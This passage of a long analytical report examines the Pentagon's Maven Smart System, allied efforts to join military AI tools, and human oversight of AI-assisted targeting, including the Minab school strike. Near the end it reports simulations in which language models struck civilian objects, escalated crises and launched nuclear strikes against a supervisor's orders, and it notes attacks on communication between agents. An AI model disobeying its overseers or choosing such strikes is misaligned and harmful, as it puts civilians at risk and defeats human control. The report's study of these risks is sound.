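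But all of these examples involve adding tools to MSS or replacing parts of it. Lock-in depends on whether a customer can move its data and workflows out, and nobody has published evidence of a command doing that. Stanley's faster vendor selection doesn't help much either if the winner then waits more than a year for security approval. Licenses were probably the right way to get MSS into use quickly, but they become a worse deal as more of the department's work moves into the system, unless the Pentagon pays to keep the option of leaving. A supplier's power over how the military uses its product is a separate issue from price.

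### Who runs the program

The Pentagon has changed its mind about the organization around MSS more often than about MSS itself. Earlier in 2026, leaders suggested creating an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office, which would have combined MSS with the AI office's Edge Data Mesh into a new platform with its own program of record. The Pentagon has not announced creating the office.

That summer Army Col. Molly Solsbury became director of the MSS program, and anonymous sources told DefenseScoop that she was also leading work on the proposed office. By November 24 another anonymous source said that she no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were unfilled. If that source is right, she was director for only a few months, and the September deadline passed during that time.

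The AI office changed its name because President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. Stanley said its programs and partnerships would continue without interruption. The new website lists only two leaders, Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, while the old one listed more. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that it matters who runs a program like Maven.

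Turnover has affected integration before. At least three people have led the AI office since 2024, and GAO linked the office's change of plan for its data layer to new leadership. Yet MSS kept growing under all of them, which suggests that it depends more on demand from the commands and on the deputy secretary than on the head of the office. The vacancies are a bigger threat to work that commanders are less likely to ask for, such as testing, retiring old systems and negotiating the terms of an exit from Palantir.

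### Events that would settle the point

The final defense spending act for fiscal 2027 will matter most. If Congress gives Mission Command Applications $1.5 billion or more, it will have largely accepted the plan. An amount near the 2026 level would leave MSS as a popular tool with a limited number of licenses. The program has perhaps a 70 percent chance of getting at least $1 billion, since the Senate committee came close to the requested total and MSS has just been used in a war. The main risk is a second full-year continuing resolution.

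The fiscal 2028 request, due in early 2027, will then show whether the Pentagon still plans to spend more than $1.9 billion a year. A large cut would be strong evidence against the forecast of a single platform, because the Pentagon has promoted the idea. The same documents may also show whether MSS has a permanent office, and a named director alone would be a good sign.

Before it signs another large order, the Pentagon could test how locked in it is to Palantir. It would export one headquarters' data, ontology and main workflows, and give a rival company six months to reproduce them on a separate network. It would then publish the cost and list what the rival couldn't rebuild. If the rival succeeded at a modest price, officials could extend the Palantir agreement with less worry. If it failed, the Pentagon would know how much leaving would cost while it still had billions of dollars in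 orders to bargain with.

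## Whether other militaries are moving the same way

Most of the larger militaries are trying to join their AI tools, but they disagree about whose software should do it. Several want a national platform because they don't want the American one. The Pentagon is only now finding out what it would cost to leave Palantir, while other governments can consider that cost before they sign. For them, Palantir would also be a foreign supplier as well as a private one.

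Each military's progress is easy to overstate because officials describe plans and working systems in much the same language. A doctrine or strategy sets out how a force wants to fight, and a contract shows that someone has committed money. Only a few of the cases below have a fielded system, meaning one that staff use in their ordinary work.

### NATO's version of Maven

NATO is the clearest case of consolidation outside the United States. Its communications agency completed the purchase of a NATO version of MSS on March 25, 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The system is for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations.

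The software spread quickly through NATO's headquarters. By March 2026 it was running at the supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands. A third command, in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to get it that spring. Vice Adm. James Morley, the deputy commander at Norfolk, told Janes (2026), "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." On June 22, less than 15 months after the purchase, NATO declared that the system had "full technical operational capability". Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that the system had met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements and could now run on classified networks for exercises and real missions.

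"Technical" in that declaration means that the software works and that NATO's security authorities accept it, but not necessarily that staff have reorganized their work around it. Morley's remark came only three months earlier. However, NATO appears to be using the system. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* reports that staff used it in a 2025 exercise called Steadfast Duel. In July 2026 the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал relayed a report in The Times that NATO was using it to follow Russian forces, analyze intelligence and plan operations.

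Allied Command Operations said in 2025 that the purpose of MSS was to connect several command and communications systems so that data from older systems and outside applications could be shared, Janes reported. This gives users a shared picture, and because MSS also handles targeting and planning, it can support linked workflows. NATO did not formally test MSS alongside members' other systems in its main interoperability exercise that year, for what an official called technical reasons.

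MSS has not taken over all the work at headquarters either. Over the same period, NATO was rolling out separate command software for its land forces, starting in Izmir, Turkey, and at Brunssum, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. Its planners expected to finish by the end of March 2026. Brunssum therefore received two new command systems within about a year, although one would expect to see MSS taking over the work of other tools there first if that were happening.

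The purchase also covers less than it seems to, because NATO's headquarters command few forces in peacetime. The brigades, ships and aircraft belong to the members, who choose their own software. A German brigade assigned to a NATO operation may appear on the NATO map while its own staff use different software. AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* describes a rollout team of eight people with two US Army officers in charge. A team that small can't persuade 32 governments to adopt a product, though it can install one in a few headquarters.

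### Britain's digital targeting web

In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the British government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the services. In the government's example, a sensor on a ship or in space finds a target, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. The plan calls for linked workflows and perhaps joint recommendations, since decision-makers would need help choosing among the jet, the drone and the cyber operation.

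The word "web" suggests many connected systems, and early work fits that description. In May 2025, the British Army tried out a smaller reconnaissance and strike network called Asgard in Estonia, using products from several companies. British troops have also practiced connecting with American ones. More than 6,000 personnel from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France and New Zealand took part in a US Army experiment in the spring of 2025, according to *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) in The Watch, a US military magazine. Britain and Canada joined a US Air Force trial of AI for battle management in November 2025.

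In September 2025 the British Ministry of Defence announced its own partnership with Palantir on planning and targeting software, with possible work worth up to £750 million over five years. Britain could therefore end up like the US Army, with many applications around a core that one company supplies. So far the targeting web is a funded plan that has had some trials, and the 2027 deadline for joining three services' systems is short given how long the American attempts took.

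### France, Germany and the search for another supplier

France is building its own platform, Arcadia, which uses AI to combine battlefield data into a single operational picture. Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the French procurement agency, said it would have several suppliers. He expected to award at least some contracts by the end of 2026 and to have a version ready for field use by mid-2027, according to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a November 17 Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. An earlier French program, Artemis, was also meant to be a sovereign rival to Palantir, but it went through years of delays and political embarrassment, according to The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*

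Germany has made the most explicit refusal. Vice Adm. Thomas Daum, who heads the military's cyber command, said in April that he didn't see a purchase of Palantir's software "happening at all at the moment". His reason, quoted by Ludwig Burger of Reuters, was that giving industry staff access to the national military database was "simply inconceivable". He said the military was interested in what the software could do, and he didn't cite a technical review that had found a fault in it.

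By September Germany was looking at 30 AI tools. The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026) reported that Daum hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028. By November Germany had narrowed the list to a handful of products, none of them Palantir's. A person familiar with the choice told Reuters that the candidates wouldn't match Palantir but would be good enough, and should provide about 80 percent of what the military needs within a year.

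France and Germany have tried to do this together. On July 17, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a declaration on a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defense, with Arcadia as the starting point (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). Seven weeks later the agreement looked weaker. According to internal German notes obtained by Politico, working with Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts" to build a German platform, though Germany must still share information with the French system. Officials in Berlin feared replacing dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. Brussels had also refused to fund Arcadia as a project of common European interest (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*).

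The Germans accept the need for a single platform but object to one that isn't German. If every country took the same position, each would have a well-integrated army, but there would be new barriers between those armies.

European companies see a market in this. Helsing, a German defense company, launched Clarity in November 2026. It runs hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, on the customer's own servers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Helsing Clarity aims to 'connect what is seen to what is struck'*. That design addresses Daum's objection, although Clarity is too new to have a record in war to compare with that of MSS. ChapsVision, a French company, has already replaced Palantir in the intelligence services. Politico reported in May that Germany's domestic intelligence agency had chosen it, as The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash*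 (2026) noted. ChapsVision has bought 29 firms, partly to be "German in Germany, Italian in Italy", as an executive put it, which suggests that it expects buyers to prefer domestic suppliers.

Smaller allies have gone in different directions. The Dutch use some Palantir software and want a European replacement within two years. Their procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, told Reuters that Europe has plenty of AI knowledge but that it is "very fragmented". Poland signed a letter of intent with Palantir in October 2025 and was still evaluating European rivals the following June, The Star reported. By the end of November it had signed a contract for MSS, Adamowski reported. Poland borders Ukraine, Belarus and Russia's Kaliningrad region, and it probably sees waiting until 2028 as riskier than the Netherlands does.

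### Israel's linked tools

Israel was using AI targeting tools heavily before most of these projects began. The best-known accounts come from anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in 2023 and 2024. They described three programs: the Gospel, which proposed buildings to strike; Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants; and a third that alerted staff when a marked person entered their family home. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that software called Fire Factory took targets the military had already approved, worked out the munitions needed, assigned the targets to aircraft and drones, and proposed a schedule.

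Together, these tools cover several steps of the kill chain, and the output of one is input for the next. By the officers' account, Israel had linked them into workflows for some tasks, with recommendations at several points. The Israeli military disputed part of this, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denying that it used an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one.

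Israel's experience is evidence that a military can connect its tools closely without first buying a single platform. This was easier for Israel because it fights close to home, its intelligence and air staffs belong to one national military, and it doesn't have to release data to a coalition before it can act. A military without those advantages may not be able to do the same. The reporting also doesn't show how much of the transfer between the programs was automatic.

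### China: an ambitious doctrine and many contracts

China's military has a doctrine for this kind of integration that is at least as ambitious as CJADC2. The Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military described a "core operational concept" called multi-domain precision warfare, in which a network would use big data and AI to find weak points in an enemy's military system and forces from all the services would strike them together. The idea builds on an older view of modern war as a contest between whole systems, which a 2018 RAND study by Jeffrey Engstrom describes using Chinese military texts. Chinese planners model a fighting force as separate parts for command, strikes, information warfare, reconnaissance and support, which are joined in order to break the connections between the enemy's parts.

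China then reorganized its forces, creating an Information Support Force in April 2024 to build and run the military's networks. The Pentagon's reports also describe an Integrated Command Platform, already in use at several levels of command, through which units share intelligence, logistics and weather information. The recommendations and automated strikes in the doctrine go beyond sharing information, and public sources can't confirm how much of that capability Chinese units have.

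Chinese specialists are less confident than Chinese military doctrine suggests. Sam Bresnick of CSET read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found concerns about collecting and managing military data, the reliability of AI and network security. GAO has raised similar concerns about the Pentagon. Specialists who want funding have a reason to emphasize shortcomings, just as the Pentagon has a reason to emphasize Chinese strengths. Still, China has the same data problem even though it is a one-party state that can order its services to cooperate and buys from its own companies.

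China's military AI contracts also look less unified than its doctrine. A 2025 CSET study of 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 found state-owned defense groups and research institutes among the leading winners, along with many newer private companies and universities. A military that buys from so many suppliers needs common standards or a strong integrator. China has a clear advantage in having far fewer foreign partners to connect, because it doesn't plan to fight as part of a large coalition.

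### Brazil: a design on paper

Most countries have neither the Pentagon's money nor a war that forces them to move quickly. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI tools under discussion for Brazil's forces mostly detect, classify or track things in isolation, leaving an operator to combine the results. The same complaint applies to many of these countries.

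A proposal from a Brazilian aeronautics institute would put a coordinating program above the separate tools of the army, navy and air force. If an officer asked about an unidentified aircraft, for example, the coordinator would split the request among several agents. One might check radar, another intercepted signals and a third intelligence reports, each with access only to the data it needs. The coordinator would then present options with supporting evidence, and a person would have to approve any action that affects a weapon. This system would reach the level of joint recommendations on the five-level scale without replacing the existing tools.

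The design would reduce foreign dependence at low cost by running open models such as Meta's Llama or France's Mistral on Brazilian government machines. The foreign makers couldn't withdraw models already installed there, but Brazil would have to do without later improvements if relations soured.

Braga and colleagues acknowledge that agents get less reliable as tasks become longer, and that attacks on communication between agents have succeeded up to 100 percent of the time where designers built in no safeguards. They propose testing a prototype in a simulated joint exercise and measuring, among other things, how often officers override it. No prototype exists yet, and the paper is an academic proposal, not Brazilian doctrine.

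### How far each case has got

| Case | What it would join | Level | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO commands | Data from members and older command systems, in MSS | Shared picture and linked workflows | Fielded in several headquarters |
| Poland | Data for military decisions, in MSS | Not public | Contract |
| Britain | Sensors, headquarters and weapons of all services | Linked workflows | Funded plan, with trials of parts |
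| France | Battlefield data, in Arcadia | Shared picture | In development, first contracts due |
| Germany | National military data, with AI analysis | Shared data and picture | Choosing a supplier |
| Israel | Intelligence, targeting and air-planning tools | Linked workflows for some tasks | Fielded, as separate tools |
| China | Sensors, command and strike forces | Shared picture now, joint recommendations or more in doctrine | Partly fielded, partly doctrine |
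| Brazil | Tools of the three services | Joint recommendations | Academic proposal |

Of the fielded systems, only NATO's relies on a single commercial platform, which NATO bought from the American supplier while an American was its supreme commander. Israel connected separate tools, and China has its own command platform. Ukraine built Delta and, according to Reuters, also uses MSS widely, so a country can run a national system and an American one side by side. The forecast that one platform will absorb the rest therefore has much less support abroad than in the United States.

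### Why allies want the American system

Palantir's system appeals to militaries mainly because it works and is available. Gen. Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands NATO's forces, told Reuters he had yet to find anything else that combined such varied data so flexibly. Adm. Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of NATO's modernization, had less reason to favor an American product, but he told Politico that Europe had no alternative to Palantir.

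Sharing one system with Washington also removes a lot of translation. If Polish and American staff both use MSS, a launcher that one marks can mean the same thing to the other. MSS also has the tools CSIS described for requesting the release of American intelligence. But a common product doesn't change the rules on classified data, as the earlier example of Australia and Japan shows, so allies would work faster with the records they are already allowed to see and gain little on the rest.

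### Kill switches and other kinds of dependence

Europe's fears became more concrete in October 2026, when Ukraine reported that its Starshield terminals, which use SpaceX's satellites, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms. The failure hampered the interceptor drones Ukraine uses against Russian attacks. American and Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave conflicting explanations. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). Nobody has publicly established that motive.

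Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, responded within days. "There are no kill switches," he told Reuters, and he said that neither Palantir nor the US government could turn the software off remotely. In answer to Daum, he said that customers decide whether Palantir staff help run the system, and that any who do are citizens of the customer's country and hold the right clearance.

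Mosley's answer is plausible but incomplete. A satellite company can restrict its service at any time because it controls the satellites, whereas software on a government's servers can keep running when the supplier disapproves. But the customer also needs security fixes, new connections, up-to-date AI models and a renewed license, and Washington could stop an American company from supplying any of them. A system cut off in this way might work well for a month but have serious problems after a year. On the day Reuters published Mosley's assurance, *Palantir chief* (Coulter, 2026) reported his view that Europe must "accept some dependency" on American technology. The two statements are consistent, and the second is probably the better summary.

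In December 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik published the findings of an internal review in which Swiss army staff concluded that they couldn't technically rule out American authorities gaining access to data in Palantir's software. Palantir rejected that conclusion. The review is the nearest thing to a public security assessment of the company by a European military. It described a risk and did not find that any data had leaked.

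A military that builds its own targeting tools can still depend on an outside company's cloud services, and suppliers sometimes withdraw them. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled certain cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry after reports that the military was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

The disagreement is partly about how likely a country is to lose American support, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose MSS would meet all of a country's needs and the national system 80 percent of them, as in the German estimate. If losing American support made MSS worthless, the national system would be the better choice once the chance of losing it in a crisis passed 20 percent. If MSS kept half its value without support, that threshold would rise to 40 percent. Few European officials would have put the chance anywhere near that high ten years ago. Palantir's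 chief executive, Alex Karp, has accused those who now turn away from American technology of recklessness, according to *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026). His argument is stronger for a country that expects to fight soon than for one that can wait for its national system to meet the remaining 20 percent of its needs.

### Signs of convergence

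Militaries could converge on the same product or only on the same way of connecting different products. The main sign of the first would be a large European military buying MSS for its own forces after refusing it. Germany is the best test. If its prototype slips well past the second quarter of 2027 while Poland's system is working, the pressure on Berlin will grow. The chance that Germany signs a contract for MSS by the end of 2028 is perhaps only one in ten, because Daum objected on principle and the shortlist excludes Palantir.

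Convergence on common standards is more likely, and it would show up in exercises first. By late 2027 France should have a working version of Arcadia, Germany a prototype and Britain at least part of its targeting web. NATO could then ask staff from each country to pass data on a moving target through all these systems and MSS without retyping anything, and publish how many details were lost. If the German and French platforms can exchange targets with each other as easily as with NATO's headquarters, Europe will have the federation its ministers describe. If they can exchange them only through MSS, the American platform will be the hub even for the countries that declined to buy it.

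## What integration changes about human oversight

The people who check a strike will increasingly see the target through whichever product becomes the hub. The American safeguards against wrongful strikes developed while intelligence officers, lawyers and operators worked from separate systems. Integration leaves most of those safeguards in place, but it changes what the people who apply them can notice and how much time they have to check a strike.

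### The safeguards and their reach

When American staff propose a target, a military lawyer advises the commander on whether it is a lawful military objective, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and what precautions could reduce that harm. The commander then decides, within rules of engagement that may be stricter than the law. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, commanders must presume that a person or building is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. The legal review therefore depends heavily on the target file, because if the file describes a building as part of a military base, the lawyer starts with that presumption already overturned.

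Weapons go through a separate review, governed mainly by the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. Weapons with autonomous functions must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive leaves undefined. They also need realistic testing, further testing after changes, and a legal review. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most such systems need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this in urgent cases. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has chosen, don't need this approval.

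Software that only recommends targets falls outside the directive unless it is part of a weapon. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but it treats finding and prioritizing targets as semi-autonomous functions when a weapon performs them. It applies if software inside a missile battery highlights a launcher truck for the crew, but most likely doesn't if MSS highlights the same truck for an officer who then orders a strike. A lawyer could argue that it applies in both cases, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as weapons together with the related equipment they need. But officials still read the directive as covering drones and munitions, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

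The CSIS analysts Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the directive to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons. Their proposed definition would still exclude a program that needs a person to approve every recommendation, although they also want to include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. They are concerned about software that will soon act alone, but people are already approving more and more of what software proposes.

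President Trump ordered an update of the directive on June 5, 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon had until September 3 to complete it and must now review the directive every year. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a quick rewrite sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. No revised directive appears to have been published by late 2026, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy.

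Another order in the memorandum called for a policy on AI in national security systems generally, also within 90 days, and for standard testing methods within 120 days. This order may matter more for MSS because the policy and testing methods could cover decision-support systems that the weapons directive does not.

Congress is considering its own rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require human supervision, a way to stop a system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work, but the administration has proposed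 cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Allies use different standards for human oversight. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, found three policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners, including Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement". If American and British officers approve targets in the same software, its designers will have to decide whose standard the approval screen follows.

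### Fewer people handle the information

Staff who moved a target by hand through the eight or nine systems Stanley described might have looked at it eight times, though checking it wasn't their job. If each look independently caught one error in 20, the eight looks together would catch about a third of all errors (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34 percent).

A single purpose-built check that caught half the errors would do better than all eight accidental ones. The loss is therefore easy to repair, and MSS already prompts users to confirm or reject the labels its vision models produce. But nobody ever wrote the accidental checks into a procedure. When engineers automate a transfer, no requirement disappears and no office objects, so perhaps nobody will ask for a replacement.

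### One record, one mistake

Suppose 1,000 wrong targets reach an image analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer, each of whom misses 10 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, one wrong target gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000). If they all look at the same faulty record and miss the same errors, 100 wrong targets get through, as many as with a single reviewer.

Real reviews fall somewhere between full independence and full dependence, and even a little dependence greatly increases the number of errors that get through. If the reviewers make the same decision on a tenth of the errors and judge the rest independently, about 11 wrong targets get through, eleven times as many as with full independence. Adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same record would reduce this only to about ten, while one who missed just as many errors but worked from a separate source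 would reduce it to about one.

Even before AI, several reviews that relied on the same data could in effect amount to one. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence staff had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to check targets didn't have the embassy's correct location, so the later reviews missed the error. The only real doubt came from an intelligence officer who had information the databases lacked and questioned the target by phone, but the strike went ahead.

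A fused record makes such dependence more common, since everyone's map, strike request and no-strike check draw on it. Planning software can then build on a mistake in the record. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a proposed design that runs from intelligence preparation to the choice of a plan. Park, Shim and Kim warn that if the first step is imprecise, predictions of what the enemy will do become much less accurate and the plans based on them may fail. By then the original error is several steps back, and the officer sees a plausible plan.

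### Less time for each target

A targeting cell with 20 people on duty around the clock has 480 hours of staff time a day. That allows 8.7 hours per target at the XVIII Airborne Corps' recorded rate of 55 targets a day, and under six minutes at the 5,000 a day that officials hope for. Both figures are halved if the cell has only 20 members in total, working 12-hour shifts. One lawyer on duty at all times could give each target 26 minutes at the lower rate and 17 seconds at the higher one.

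Supporters can reply that staff don't have to divide their time equally. If they dismiss 4,500 of the 5,000 candidates in a minute each, that takes 75 hours and leaves 405 hours for the other 500, or almost 49 minutes each. Wrongly dismissing a target may mean missing a military opportunity, but it doesn't kill civilians, so a quick rejection is much safer than a quick approval.

This works only if few candidates need careful review. If 2,500 do, the average time per candidate falls to about ten minutes, and the lawyer has about half a minute for each. Commanders could set a minimum review time and accept fewer strikes on busy days, but the software is meant to remove that limit on the number of strikes.

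### Parts that pass their own tests

Suppose a vision model reports a truck as a possible launcher with 62 percent confidence, and the software that translates the report for the next program drops the score. Ranking software then puts the truck near the top of its list, and a language model summarizes the case as a confirmed mobile launcher near a road. The vision model gave a reasonable score, the translator followed its specification, and the ranking was correct for the data it received. Only the summary contains a plain error, and that error would be hard to find by testing the language model on its own.

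Testers need to run whole cases through the joined system and compare the final recommendation with the truth. Directive 3000.09 requires testing for "unanticipated emergent behavior" in weapons, but no equivalent public rule covers a chain of decision-support tools. Park and colleagues note that security restrictions also keep evaluations of complete planning systems scarce.

Frequent updates make integrated systems harder to oversee. If a system joins ten programs and the supplier of each releases a new version every 90 days, the combination changes about 40 times a year, or every nine days. No test office can run a full field trial that often. Engineers could rerun a fixed set of several thousand past cases after every update and send any changed results to a person. This would catch many new faults quickly, but not those that appear only when an enemy does something unexpected.

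### What a joined system adds

An integrated system can keep a single log of who saw a target, what data they had, and who approved it. With separate programs, investigators have to reconstruct this from chat messages, slides and people's memories. A useful log would store the date of each image, the version of each model, its confidence score, the alternatives it ranked lower and the time each reviewer spent. A commander could use it to find out within a day that one shift was approving strikes in 20 seconds. The log would record how long a reviewer kept a page open, but not whether they were thinking about it.

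MSS shows civilians on the same map as targets, so an officer who previously had to request that information from another office may now see a hospital next to a launcher.

Automatic transfer also prevents copying errors. If staff retype each target's position three times and make one mistake per 200 entries, 55 targets a day would produce nearly one wrong position a day. At 5,000 targets a day there would be 75, too many for any force to work safely while retyping positions by hand.

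Keeping systems separate can also lead to deaths. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet over the Iraqi border area, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the operators lacked a wider picture of the airspace that might have revealed the error. The case supports arguments both for and against integration, because the operators trusted the software's label and had no connected source to check it against.

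### How far people follow the machine

Wood and colleagues list the main concerns about decision-support systems, including automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it) and action bias (a preference for acting over waiting). They review earlier research and report no new experiment. They also cite a defense of deferring to such systems under some conditions, which is reasonable. If software is right 95 percent of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 80 percent of the time, a reviewer who keeps overruling it will do harm. Oversight then depends on whether the reviewer can recognize the cases the software gets wrong.

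There is little recent experimental evidence on military staff who use integrated systems. In one of the largest relevant experiments, from 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with and without advice from people or AI. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public and had no commander waiting for an answer. If the pattern holds for soldiers, an eight-hour operator course may bring many of them to the level of knowledge at which people rely on AI too much.

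Accounts from Gaza suggest that people relying on a military AI tool under pressure may check its output only briefly. An Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine in 2024 that he had spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender program marked, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military disputes the magazine's description of how it used the program, and one officer's recollection can't establish the usual practice.

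In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models played the states in each crisis and chose actions over several turns, including what to strike. All three sometimes chose civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns.

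These were general-purpose models not adapted for military use, and newer ones have since replaced them. They also acted with no staff to reject their choices. The gap between the models still suggests that changing a model can change how a system treats civilians. When the Pentagon ordered Claude out of its vendors' products in 2026, the replacement model in MSS could have made the system's recommendations more or less cautious. Only a test on identical cases before and after the change would show which.

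### The school in Minab

The best-documented case of civilian harm that may involve these tools is the strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Reports put the death toll between 150 and 175, including at least 123 children. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (Hindustan Times, 2026) called it the worst harm to civilians from an American operation in decades.

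The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by late October. Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed. Erfan relays this account in a partisan newsletter under a headline that blames AI alone, which goes further than the officials did. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) summarized the finding more carefully as outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, identifies the basic fault as the failure to adequately update the military's record of the site after the site changed.

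| Question | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did American missiles hit the school? | Yes, according to the Pentagon review as officials described it, and a UN mission |
| How many people died? | The UN mission counted 157, and other reports range from 150 to 175 |
| Was the intelligence out of date? | Yes, according to officials who described the review |
| Did MSS recommend the site? | Bloomberg reported that it did, but the Pentagon has not published a finding |
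| Did a person approve the strike? | Probably, but there is no published record |
| Would the strike have happened without AI? | Unknown |
| Was it a war crime? | The UN mission cited grounds to believe so, but no court has ruled |

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) includes the UN findings and the report about MSS. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on October 23 that he believed a person had made the final decision in the Minab strike. He is probably right, given how American forces approve strikes, but he was offering an opinion. Even if a person did approve the strike, that would not establish what they saw, how old the imagery was or how long they took to decide.

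If the officials' account is accurate, Minab closely resembles Belgrade, where an outdated record misled several reviewers with no AI involved, so a human-only process could have made the same error. But according to the officials, the Pentagon had also cut the staff who work on protecting civilians and was relying more on software for the analysis, and both changes would make such an error harder to catch. One strike can't show how often such errors happen, and most of the campaign's more than 13,000 targets have had far less scrutiny.

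### Links to nuclear command

The fourth of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joining its command systems was to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite this as a reason for AI researchers to take part in arms control. Nuclear command includes the sensors that warn of an attack, the networks that carry the warning and the orders, and the procedure the president uses to decide. Joining the networks could help commanders communicate if an enemy destroyed one path, but it could also let an error or an intruder in a conventional system affect what nuclear commanders see.

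Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, was among the combatant commands using MSS by March 2026. That alone doesn't mean it uses MSS for nuclear work, and there is no public evidence that the software is part of the launch procedure. AI is more likely to enter nuclear decisions through advice. A language model that summarizes radar warnings for a senior officer in the few minutes available could influence the officer's view of whether an attack was real, even though it would never decide to launch.

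The rules mostly address the launch decision itself. The Senate draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, Liang reports, but it leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in June. A policy statement in the fiscal 2025 defense act supports requiring human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. Biden administration guidance went further, barring agencies from using AI in ways that removed people from actions critical to those decisions. Trump's June memorandum rescinded that guidance and the 2024 memorandum behind it. The new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though its classified annex may.

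Simulations give some reason for caution. Fujimoto and Benz summarize a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases most of them chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. Both studies gave models a power that no government has given them, and their scenarios may have encouraged dramatic choices. But a mistaken nuclear launch cannot be undone, so a low rate of such errors is not very reassuring.

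### Measuring oversight

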